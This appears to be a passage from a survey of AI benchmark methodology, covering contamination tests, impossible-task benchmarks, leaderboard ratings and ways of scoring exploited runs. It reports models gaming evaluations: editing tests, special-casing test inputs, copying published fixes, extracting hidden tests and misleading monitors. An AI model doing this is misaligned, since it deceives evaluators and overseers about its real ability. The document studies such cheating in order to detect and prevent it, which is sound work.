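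The harness and prompt also have to stay the same. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research organization Center for AI Safety (CAIS), GPT-5.4 nano scores 37.4% in one harness and 52.1% in another, a gap as large as Opus 4.8's drop. Jain found that telling a model to keep working without stopping increased its attempts to cheat. Because of these effects, even larger gaps are hard to interpret without knowing the full set-up. For example, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a secondary account, reports a 21.48-point gap between GLM-5.2's scores with and without measures against exploits.

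An evaluator can't block a shortcut in a model's reasoning, but can tell the model not to use it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies correct answers that models reached by guessing or searching when the problem called for a derivation. For example, when asked to find six consecutive primes with a given product, one model took the sixth root of the product and tested nearby numbers until some fitted.

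Telling models to avoid such shortcuts, and allowing them to abstain, cut accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were correct and that the model judge classed as shortcut-free fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. Of the 13.3 points lost, 7.3 came from answers the judge had classed as shortcuts and 6.0 from answers it had accepted. The instruction may have led models to abstain on problems they could have solved, since abstentions rose from zero to 27.3%. The judge may also have missed some shortcuts before the change, as it caught only 61% of those that experts had confirmed.

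### Rewriting the items

An evaluator can rewrite an item so that its answer changes in a known way. If a question asks for the cost of 12 pens at $3 each, changing 12 to 14 moves the answer from $36 to $42. A system that still answers $36 is probably recalling the original answer, while one that answers $40 has more likely made an ordinary mistake. Evaluators can therefore learn as much from the wrong answers as from the size of the drop in score.

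*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which the Kimi K3.1 model stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests in 23.3% of its attempts, although the rules were not in its instructions. Its predecessor never did so. When the auditors edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule. A capable model might infer an unstated requirement, but it would have no basis for inferring one that the task contradicts.

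The other approach changes an item's wording but not its answer. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each model's performance on the original items and on paraphrases of them. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, so a higher score on the originals suggests memorization. Comparing each model with itself is more reliable than comparing models that were exposed to an item with models that weren't, because newer models tend to be both more exposed and more capable.

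Rewriting an item can accidentally make it harder. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, avoid this by changing the item after the system has answered it. Each task describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The system must find a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A scorer that checks only the labels will also accept a list of the eastbound trains by name, which involves no reasoning about their features.

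Isomorphic perturbation testing renames every train and car but keeps colors and other features the same, then applies the system's original answer to the renamed trains. The answer still works if it states a general rule, but fails if it lists the original names. Since the system answers only once, harder items, lost tools or an unfamiliar format can't explain the difference between the two results.

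Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, with 250 at each of four difficulty levels. A shortcut is an answer that passed the original check but failed after the renaming. The scores below combine the accuracy and shortcut counts that Helff and colleagues published.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Score on the hardest 250, labels only | Score after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
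| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 77% | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% | 1% |

Judged by the label check alone, GPT-5 nano would have beaten GPT-5 on the hardest tasks, but it found a general rule for only 3% of them. More computation also led GPT-5 mini to use more shortcuts, from none at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because no model trained without it used any. This comparison is only suggestive, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models that did have such training also used no shortcuts. They got stronger evidence by training two copies of a small model, rewarding one for passing the label check and the other for passing after the renaming. In the first copy, a gap between the two measures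 opened at about step 250 and reached roughly 3.5 on a 10-point scale by step 500, while in the second it stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of puzzle.

Most rewritten items need a new run, so a change in difficulty could again explain a drop in score. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and changed tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models may be overfitted to the original tasks, but the changed tasks may be harder. With only 89 tasks, the standard error of each drop could be as high as 6 or 7 points.

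To check for added difficulty, an evaluator can make the same kinds of change to new tasks that no system has seen. If scores fall as much on those tasks, the changes themselves made the tasks harder. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) recommends reporting both scores with their intervals and choosing the changes before scoring. Otherwise an evaluator could try several rewrites and publish the one with the largest drop.

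### Using fresh items of matched difficulty

A system can't have memorized items written after its training ended. If it does worse on new items than on equally hard old ones, contamination is the likely cause.

Early tests for contamination needed no new questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to the published order of a test set's questions than to a shuffled order, which should not happen if the model has never seen the test set. The method could detect contamination in a model with 1.4 billion parameters and a test set of 1,000 items. It found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models. By 2024, according to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Zhang and colleagues were comparing accuracy on a benchmark with accuracy on a newly written replica.

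More recent evidence is much less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with their answers. The paper counted an item as leaked only if the full question and reference answer appeared together and neither was in the input.

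By this strict rule, 96.3% of HumanEval leaked from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, along with 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA-Main. The HumanEval figure was 73.8% for MiMo-V2.5-Base but only 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base. When the paper gave no credit for leaked items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models. That reversal doesn't fit the usual pattern in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, perhaps because exposure differed so much among these models.

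Testing a model on fresh problems would avoid two errors that can come from giving leaked items no credit. The adjustment can remove too much credit. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score was 3.66%, but the model could probably write many of those programs without having seen them. The adjustment can also remove too little. HumanEval+ uses the same problems with more thorough tests, yet the rule counted only 6.1% of it as leaked from ERNIE, probably because the reference programs differ.

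DeepSWE, for example, has 113 original tasks from 91 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI. The task writers never submitted their solutions to the projects, and the agents work without internet access. Developers can still tune their systems to a benchmark's tasks once it is popular, so these precautions don't keep it fresh forever.

Matching the difficulty is the hardest part. Suppose a system scores 80% on 500 old items and 68% on 500 new ones, while a second system that can't have seen either set scores 50% and 46%. The new items appear to be about 4 points harder, so contamination could explain the other 8 points of the first system's drop. If all the errors were independent, that 8-point difference would have a standard error of about 4.2 points, and its 95% interval would just include zero. The second system should also be about as capable as the first, because the same increase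 in difficulty can lower a strong system's score and a weak system's score by different amounts.

Matching old and new items by how often other models pass them can hide contamination. If those models have also memorized the old items, the old items will look easier than they are, and the evaluator will match them with new items that really are easy. A contaminated system will then score equally well on both. *Excess Separability* (2026) acknowledges that its own method of adjusting scores is circular in this way. Evaluators can compare difficulty more independently by giving both sets to people who have seen neither.

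Comparing leaked and unleaked items within one benchmark has a related problem. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data. If so, systems would do better on the leaked items even if memorization had no effect.

### Including tasks with no honest solution

If no honest solution can pass a task, any pass is evidence of an exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench by changing their tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value, such as 5 when the function should return 4. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5 for the same input.

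The main instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. An agent that obeyed would never pass, so Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate. GPT-5's rate was 76% on the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% on the conflicting ones and 2.9% on the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code for the exact test input, or counted how often a test called a function to return different answers to the same input. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, which satisfied two contradictory tests.

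A pass proves an exploit only if the task is impossible. Zhong and colleagues checked the SWE-bench tasks by running the original correct fix and an empty submission against the changed tests. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes that let either submission pass. LiveCodeBench had no standard solutions, so they couldn't check its tasks this way.

This check can't distinguish a contradictory test from one that doesn't run, because both reject every solution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the changes had broken their test files. The original cheating rates could be too high if agents repaired broken files in good faith and were counted as cheating, or too low if broken files kept agents from passing even with an exploit.

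A system may also have a low cheating rate because it can't operate the harness, in which case it won't pass impossible tasks either. Zhong and colleagues therefore also report scores on the original tasks, which helps when comparing ways to prevent cheating. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored those scores, though agents could still write code for particular test inputs.

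On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest instructions and 1% with the strictest, while scores on the original tasks didn't change significantly. But the loosest instructions told agents to pass all the tests, so some of that cheating was arguably what the instructions asked for. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. The rate fell further, to 9%, when the model could report a faulty task and stop working on it.

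Instructions helped much less in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. A rule about valid methods reduced the rate of reward hacking by 6.21 points, from a base above 50%. On a classification task whose data contained nothing to learn, judges classed 16.3% of solutions as reward hacking, compared with 82.5% on tasks where the training and test data shared entities. Reward hacking can therefore be less common on a task with no honest solution than on one with an easy shortcut.

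Later studies use impossible tasks to examine the causes of cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models, using 20 LiveCodeBench problems with a faulty test. *Truthgate* (2026) uses the same part of ImpossibleBench to study deterrence and detection. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives agents 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one contradictory test. It restores the original tests before checking the final code, so it can distinguish agents that edit the tests from agents that write code to fit them. It also records whether the agent reported the contradiction.

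Researchers can also use runs that pass impossible tasks to measure a detector's true-positive rate without labelling the runs by hand. Zhong and colleagues found that model-based monitors caught 86–89% of these runs on LiveCodeBench, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. Some agents misled the monitors by claiming that the wrong behaviour was needed for compatibility with older software.

The cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't measure how much exploits inflate the original score. GPT-5's 76% rate comes from tasks where every honest attempt fails, while ordinary tasks can also be passed honestly. To estimate the inflation, an evaluator still has to block the exploit on the ordinary tasks and rerun them.

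### When the score stays the same

An unchanged score may mean that the system never needed the exploit, or that the exploit still works. In Jain's study, Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web in 57% of its runs and in the project's commit history in 9%. Removing only the history would have affected few runs, and the model could have searched the web in those instead. The score might have barely changed even though the model was copying most of its successful fixes.

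Blocking the web can also leave gaps. CAIS blocked five GitHub addresses, but one agent in Jain's study found the hidden tests and correct patch on a copy of SWE-bench hosted elsewhere. CAIS also kept each project's original history in a hidden folder on the same machine, where an agent that searched thoroughly might find it. Cursor's restrictions allowed package downloads, so an agent might get a newer version of a project with the bug already fixed, as o3 did in CAISI's transcripts. CAIS and Cursor both warn that their measures may be incomplete.

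Rewritten and fresh items both miss some shortcuts. Renaming the trains, as Helff and colleagues do, exposes answers that just list train names, but not an overcomplicated rule that identifies each train by its unique combination of features. Testing the rule on new trains would expose it. Fresh items can still follow a familiar template. *Benchmark Contamination* notes that models with high scores on newly written word problems often fail when someone changes the names or numbers, or adds an irrelevant clause.

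Evaluators can check whether the change blocks a known exploit by running a script that uses it before and after the change. On a bug-fixing benchmark, the script might look for the published fix in every known location and submit it. It should pass many tasks before the change and none afterwards. If it still passes 40 of 200 tasks, up to 20 percentage points of a system's unchanged score could come from the same exploit. The script covers only known exploits, so people also need to read some of the new transcripts to look for any the system found after the old one was blocked.

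## Evaluations in which systems are compared head to head

Most benchmarks check a system's work against an answer key or a set of tests, but some evaluations compare systems with each other instead. Two systems may play each other at Go or poker, or a person or another model may read two systems' answers to the same question and choose the better one. A system's result then depends on its opponents and any judges. An exploit can be a trick that beats the particular opponents in the test, or a style of writing that wins votes without better content.

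### How wins become ratings

A plain win rate can mislead because one system may have faced weaker opponents than another. Rating systems correct for this by estimating every player's strength from the record of who beat whom. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the predicted chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

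A player with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning, and one with a 200-point lead has a 76% chance. After each game, both ratings move by a fixed step, usually 16 or 32 points, multiplied by the difference between the actual and predicted results. If a player rated 1,100 beats one rated 1,200 and the step is 32, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points, and the loser drops by the same amount.

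The Bradley–Terry model uses the same relationship but fits all the ratings at once to the full record of games. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers from language models, began with Elo and later switched to Bradley–Terry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's assumptions. The games must be an unbiased sample, and a chain of games must link every player to every other. Skill must also be transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

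Real leaderboards can depart from all three assumptions. For example, withdrawing old models removes links between the models that remain. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had reduced 205 of its 243 public models to almost no battles, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

### Cycles that a single rating hides

The three moves in rock-paper-scissors all receive the same rating. These ratings predict that each move has an even chance against the others, although one move in every pairing always wins. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) explains that the best-fitting ratings match each player's predicted total of wins to its actual total, and many different tables of results share the same totals.

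They also found a cycle among three real Go programs. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using only its value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using only its policy network, which suggests moves. The third was an unrelated program called Zen.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with extra terms for cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
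| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from multidimensional Elo, which gives each player a short list of numbers as well as a rating, so its predictions can depend on how two styles of play interact. Its closer fit is not surprising, because it used three numbers for each of eight programs to describe only 28 pairings, and predicting the results of new games would be a better test.

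An evaluator can check for cycles by hand. If a single rating per player explains the results, odds multiply. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If A wins only 50 of 100 games against C, that is about four standard errors below the prediction. One rating per player then can't describe the results, provided the two 60% figures come from many games. This check requires the win rate for each pair, but published leaderboards usually give only the ratings.

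### A player's exploitability

Even without a cycle among the tested players, a player with a high rating may have a weakness that none of its opponents used. The player's exploitability, its average loss to the best counter-strategy, measures this weakness. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side starts with an advantage, the formula is

e(π) = max u(π′, π)

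Here π is the player's strategy, meaning a complete rule for choosing moves. The counter-strategy is π′, u(π′, π) is its average payoff against π, and the maximum is over all possible π′.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. A win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1. The evaluator tests it against a pool of opponents that play scissors 80% of the time and paper 20%. Against this pool, rock earns +0.6 a game on average, paper −0.8 and scissors +0.2, so the player's average is

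0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.24

The next table compares it with a player that chooses all three moves equally often.

| Opponent | Player that favours rock | Player that chooses evenly |
|---|---|---|
| The pool | +0.24 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.40 | 0 |
| Always scissors | +0.40 | 0 |

The player that favours rock would rank first on results against the pool. But it loses 0.4 points a game to an opponent that always plays paper, so its exploitability is 0.4, while the even player's is zero. The pool's members rarely play paper, so results against them don't show this weakness.

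The general formula covers n players and games where the sides are not equal:

e(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [max uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

The bracket contains the most that player i could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. An exploitability of zero means that no player can gain by switching, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Some researchers report the largest gain instead of the average. If one player could gain 0.4 and the other 0.1, the average is 0.25 and the largest is 0.4, so evaluators should check which version each paper uses before comparing results.

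### Exact and trained counter-strategies

In rock-paper-scissors, finding the exact best response to a player takes three calculations, one for each move, because no mixture of moves can do better than the best single move. In a small card game, a program can still work through every possible situation. Go and network defence have far too many situations for this, so evaluators train an attacker against the player and measure how much it wins.

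A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better one may exist. For example, an attacker that learned to play paper half the time and rock the other half would win 0.2 points a game from the player that favours rock, which is half that player's true exploitability. The evaluator also has to measure the attacker's average score in new games. If someone trains 20 attackers and reports the best result from the games used to choose among them, luck can push the estimate above the true value.

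In the best-known example, researchers trained adversarial programs that reliably beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. Human amateurs could beat the adversarial programs but lose easily to KataGo, so the results form a cycle. An ordinary tournament among strong programs would not have revealed KataGo's weakness.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (September 2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of game-playing programs and kept the versions that did well in matches. They calculated exact best responses in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's dice, which are small games with hidden cards or dice. The resulting search method lowered exploitability in all three. In Leduc poker, it did better with 100 simulations per move than a standard method did with 1,000.

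One of the new components, a module that infers hidden information from the opponent's moves, made the programs easier to exploit. With the new search method, move preferences and position estimates, exploitability was 0.91 on Leduc poker and 0.47 on Liar's dice. Adding the module raised it to 1.21 and 0.57. Li and colleagues explain that an opponent can mislead the module by playing deceptively. They had selected the components by testing them against a fixed opponent at each stage of development, and those tests did not reveal the problem.

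The other paper, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, deals with games between an attacker and a defender of a computer network. The payoff for each pair of policies comes from running a simulator many times. The standard method keeps a pool of attackers and a pool of defenders and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the payoff for every attacker–defender pair.
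2. Find an equilibrium, a mixture of attackers and a mixture of defenders from which neither side can gain by switching to another policy in its pool.
3. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mixture and a new defender against the attackers' mixture, and add both to the pools.

The loop stops when neither new policy does better than the existing mixture. But each policy comes from limited training, so stopping shows only that this training found no improvement.

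The first step takes the most computation, and much of it is unnecessary. To check whether either side could gain by switching to another policy in its pool, an evaluator needs only the pairings in which at least one side uses a policy from its equilibrium mixture. If each side has 21 policies and each mixture contains two of them, that is 80 of the 441 pairings. If each mixture contains 12, it is 360. Lanier and colleagues simulate the pairings that seem to matter most and predict the others.

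In the first of two invented games whose true answers could be calculated, simulating 5% of the pairings in each round gave an exploitability of 2.4% of the payoff range, compared with 3.6% when simulating every pairing. That difference was not statistically significant. In the second game, simulating 5% of the pairings gave a statistically significant increase in exploitability, to 8.2% from 4.5%.

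One of the two cybersecurity simulators has language model agents as the machines on the network, and the attacker hides instructions in the content they read. On both simulators, exploitability could be measured only against fixed pools of six or seven policies per side. An exploitability of zero therefore means that no policy in the pool does better. It gives no guarantee against an attacker outside the pool, which is what a defender of a real network would worry about.

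### Nash averaging and later methods

Ratings also depend on how many similar systems are in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three have an average win rate of 50%. If someone enters a copy of C, B's average rises to 66% and A's falls to 34%, although neither system has changed. A developer could therefore improve one system's standing by entering many versions of a system it beats.

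Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to prevent this. The method finds a mixture of players that no other mixture can beat on average, or the most evenly spread one if there are several. It then rates each player by its average log-odds of winning against that mixture. In the example, A and B each get a weight of one third and the two copies of C get one sixth each, so all four players have the same rating. If the players form a clear ranking without cycles, all the weight goes to the strongest player, and every other player's rating depends on its results against that one.

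Nash averaging works for tasks as well as opponents. On 54 Atari games, it put humans in a tie for first place with the best AI agents. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the agents' apparent lead over humans came from a set of games that happened to suit them.

Nash averaging has its own weaknesses. The weights can jump after a small change in the results. In one of the paper's examples, the top player's weight goes from 0.5 to 1 as its advantage crosses a threshold. Users also can't give more weight to the tasks they care about. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks, even when results exist for many more. It also notes that copies of a player can still distort multidimensional Elo.

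*Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery and extension of a voting method called maximal lotteries. An earlier extension of Nash averaging to games with more than two players, or where both sides can gain, lost the guarantee that copies make no difference. *Deviation Ratings* proposes a general method that keeps this guarantee.

Li and colleagues likewise avoided Elo when they compared their search methods with 15 established ones on more than 400 games. They ranked the methods within each game using AlphaRank, which can represent cycles because it models how often players would switch from one method to another that beats it. They treated each game's ranking as a ballot and combined the ballots into an overall rating. The new methods ranked above every established method in more than half of 19 games not used in development.

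That result still depends on the pool, because even a rating method that handles cycles and copies perfectly can't account for an opponent that isn't in the data. When the same programs played dedicated engines, the engines won nearly every game at medium and high difficulty. Against the weakest engine settings, the programs scored 32–41% at Othello, but at most 10% at Go on a small board and 7% at chess.

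### Votes won by length and style

When people or models choose between two answers, a system may exploit the judge's preferences rather than an opponent's weaknesses. Judges often prefer long answers with headings, bold text and lists. Writing this way is an exploit if the extra length and formatting win votes without making the answer better.

One sign is that the longer of two answers wins much more than half the time, even among answers from similarly rated models. Another is a ranking that changes after the evaluator adjusts for style. Chatbot Arena's operators, who have published under the names LMSYS, LMArena and Arena, made such an adjustment in 2024. LMSYS (2024) added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the model becomes

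log-odds that A wins = r_A − r_B + γd

where the ratings are in log-odds units, d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of length, which the model estimates from the votes. The ratings r_A and r_B then describe how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. According to Arena, the ranking changed.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version in which the coefficient was 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and its answers are always one unit longer on the scale the model uses. The log-odds of a 60% win rate are 0.405. Subtracting 0.238 leaves 0.167, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%, so length would account for more than half of A's lead.

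The adjustment may remove too much. A proof with all its steps is longer than one with gaps, and voters have good reason to prefer it. Useful detail and padding both increase d, so the adjustment treats them the same way. If longer answers tend to be more complete, γ includes some of the benefit of completeness, and a model that gives thorough answers is rated lower than it should be.

Adjusting for style can remove too little of its effect, because the adjustment covers only the features someone thought to include. When LMArena added tone and emoji to its adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Adjusting for length did not stop fixed answers from fooling AlpacaEval's model judge.

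The effect of style also varies by setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the operators stopped adjusting the web search leaderboard for style in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. Other influences on votes need their own terms in the ranking model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar voting site that also adjusts for loading time. In May 2026, Arena corrected votes from a new source for two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been using.

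An experiment would separate padding from substance better than a regression can. An evaluator could have an editor lengthen a set of answers without adding information, then ask people to choose between the two versions of each. If the longer version won 58% of 400 votes, each on a different question, the preference would be about three standard errors above an even split, and the content could not explain it. Shortening a model's answers without removing information would show how many of its wins depend on length.

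### Choosing among privately tested variants

A developer can also tune a model to voters' preferences, as Meta did with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. The arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version for human preference, in a statement quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of its battles for public review and added Meta's publicly released version to the arena.

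Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers could see each variant's score and choose which to release, and the arena did not publish the others' scores. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both they and the arena's operators had a stake in the dispute that followed.

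The highest of several variants' scores is biased upward even if the variants are equally good, because it usually includes a positive error. If each score has a standard error of σ and the errors are independent, the highest score exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56σ with two variants, 1.5σ with ten and 2.0σ with 27. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The published intervals imply a σ of about 11 points, so the expected bias would be about 6 points with two variants and 22 with 27.

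LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the intervals of these two scores overlap. The gap is indeed no larger than chance would produce, but a developer who picks the higher score benefits from that chance variation. The experiment also included two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two variants.

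The size of the advantage is less certain. The paper's summary reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while its main text reports about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena replies that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula for equally good variants, this corresponds to a σ of about 5 points. The two sides' figures are therefore compatible if LMArena's analysis assumed more votes per variant than the Cohere models received.

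LMArena also argues that helping developers find their best model is a benefit, and that it publishes a score only for the model they release. Willison responds that this misses the main point, because developers can still use the scores to choose which model to release, and the hidden scores would help outsiders judge how good a developer's models usually are.

Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. The result does show that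 a model can learn to do well on this kind of question.

The paper recommended publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The operators adopted neither measure. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, as capacity allows, and shares the results with them privately. Arena does keep a public list of retired models. Since September 2025, it has also marked the score of a model it tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

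New votes reduce the bias, but some of it remains if the arena pools them with the old ones. Suppose a model enters with 3,000 votes and an 11-point bias, then collects 2,000 new votes. If every vote has the same weight, about 6.6 points of the bias remain. Calculating the score only from votes cast after release would remove the bias at once. Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, although its changelog gives no reason. New votes correct only for luck, however. A variant that won because voters liked its style would keep that advantage as long as the same kind of people voted.

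## Correcting the score and deciding what to do with the benchmark

Once reviewers find exploits in a system's runs, the evaluator has to decide how those runs affect the score. The evaluator can count them as successes, count them as failures, discard them, or block the exploit and rerun the tasks. These options can give very different scores because they measure different things.

### Four ways to score an exploited run

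In the five-strategy example, the system passed 100 of 200 tasks, 70 of them by copying a published fix. When the evaluator blocked the published fixes, it solved 20 of those 70 by itself. Treating copying as the only exploit, the four rules give these scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as success | 100/200 | 50% | How often the system earns credit by any route |
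| Count as failure | 30/200 | 15% | How often it does the work when it could copy instead |
| Discard | 30/130 | 23% | How often it succeeds in the remaining runs |
| Block the exploit and rerun | 50/200 | 25% | How often it does the work when it can't copy |

Counting exploited runs as failures measures skill and conduct together. Of two equally skilled systems, the one that copies fixes more often gets a lower score. That suits a buyer who would have to throw the copied work away, and it gives developers no reason to train systems to exploit the scorer. But it is too harsh as a measure of skill alone, because a system that copied a fix might have been able to write one.

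Discarding the copied tasks works only if copying is unrelated to whether the system could have solved the task. If a system copies mostly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are easier and the score is too high. If the system in the example could have solved only 5 of the 70 copied tasks, its score without copying would be 17.5%, but discarding them would still give 23%.

Rerunning shows what the system can do by itself, which is what most readers of a benchmark want to know. The evaluator has to rerun every task, not just the ones with exploited runs. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving any task honestly and cheats whenever it gets stuck. Reviewers would flag half its runs. Rerunning only those would give the system a second chance at each task it had failed, so it would score 75% instead of 50%.

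When a rerun is too expensive, the first two rules give limits on the score it would have produced. If the reviewers found every exploit and the other results would have stayed the same, that score must lie between 15% and 50%. Because this range is so wide, reporting both limits is much more informative than reporting either one alone.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced an even wider range. It measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time. Length here means how long a human expert takes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the original procedure, in which METR timed people on its tasks, ran each model about eight times on every task, and fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write this curve is

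P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It is the same curve as in item response theory, with the logarithm of h as the system's ability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its usual harness. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

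| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, so the choice of rule makes as much difference as two and a half years of progress at that rate.

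The results differ so much because the curve is nearly flat for long tasks. Suppose a system passes 90% of 1-hour tasks and 50% of 11-hour tasks, which gives it a time horizon of 11 hours. Counting exploits as successes then changes the result of a quarter of its runs on the 11-hour tasks, which raises its pass rate there to 75% and leaves the 1-hour rate at 90%. Its odds of success now fall from 9 to 1 at one hour to 3 to 1 at 11 hours. At that rate, the odds reach 1 to 1 after another 11-fold increase in task length, so the time horizon becomes 121 hours.

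Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best of its rivals. Its post gives no result from a rerun with the exploits blocked.

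Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the 11.3 hours is close to the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol may still be more capable, because counting cheating as failure lowers the estimate more for a model that cheats more.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

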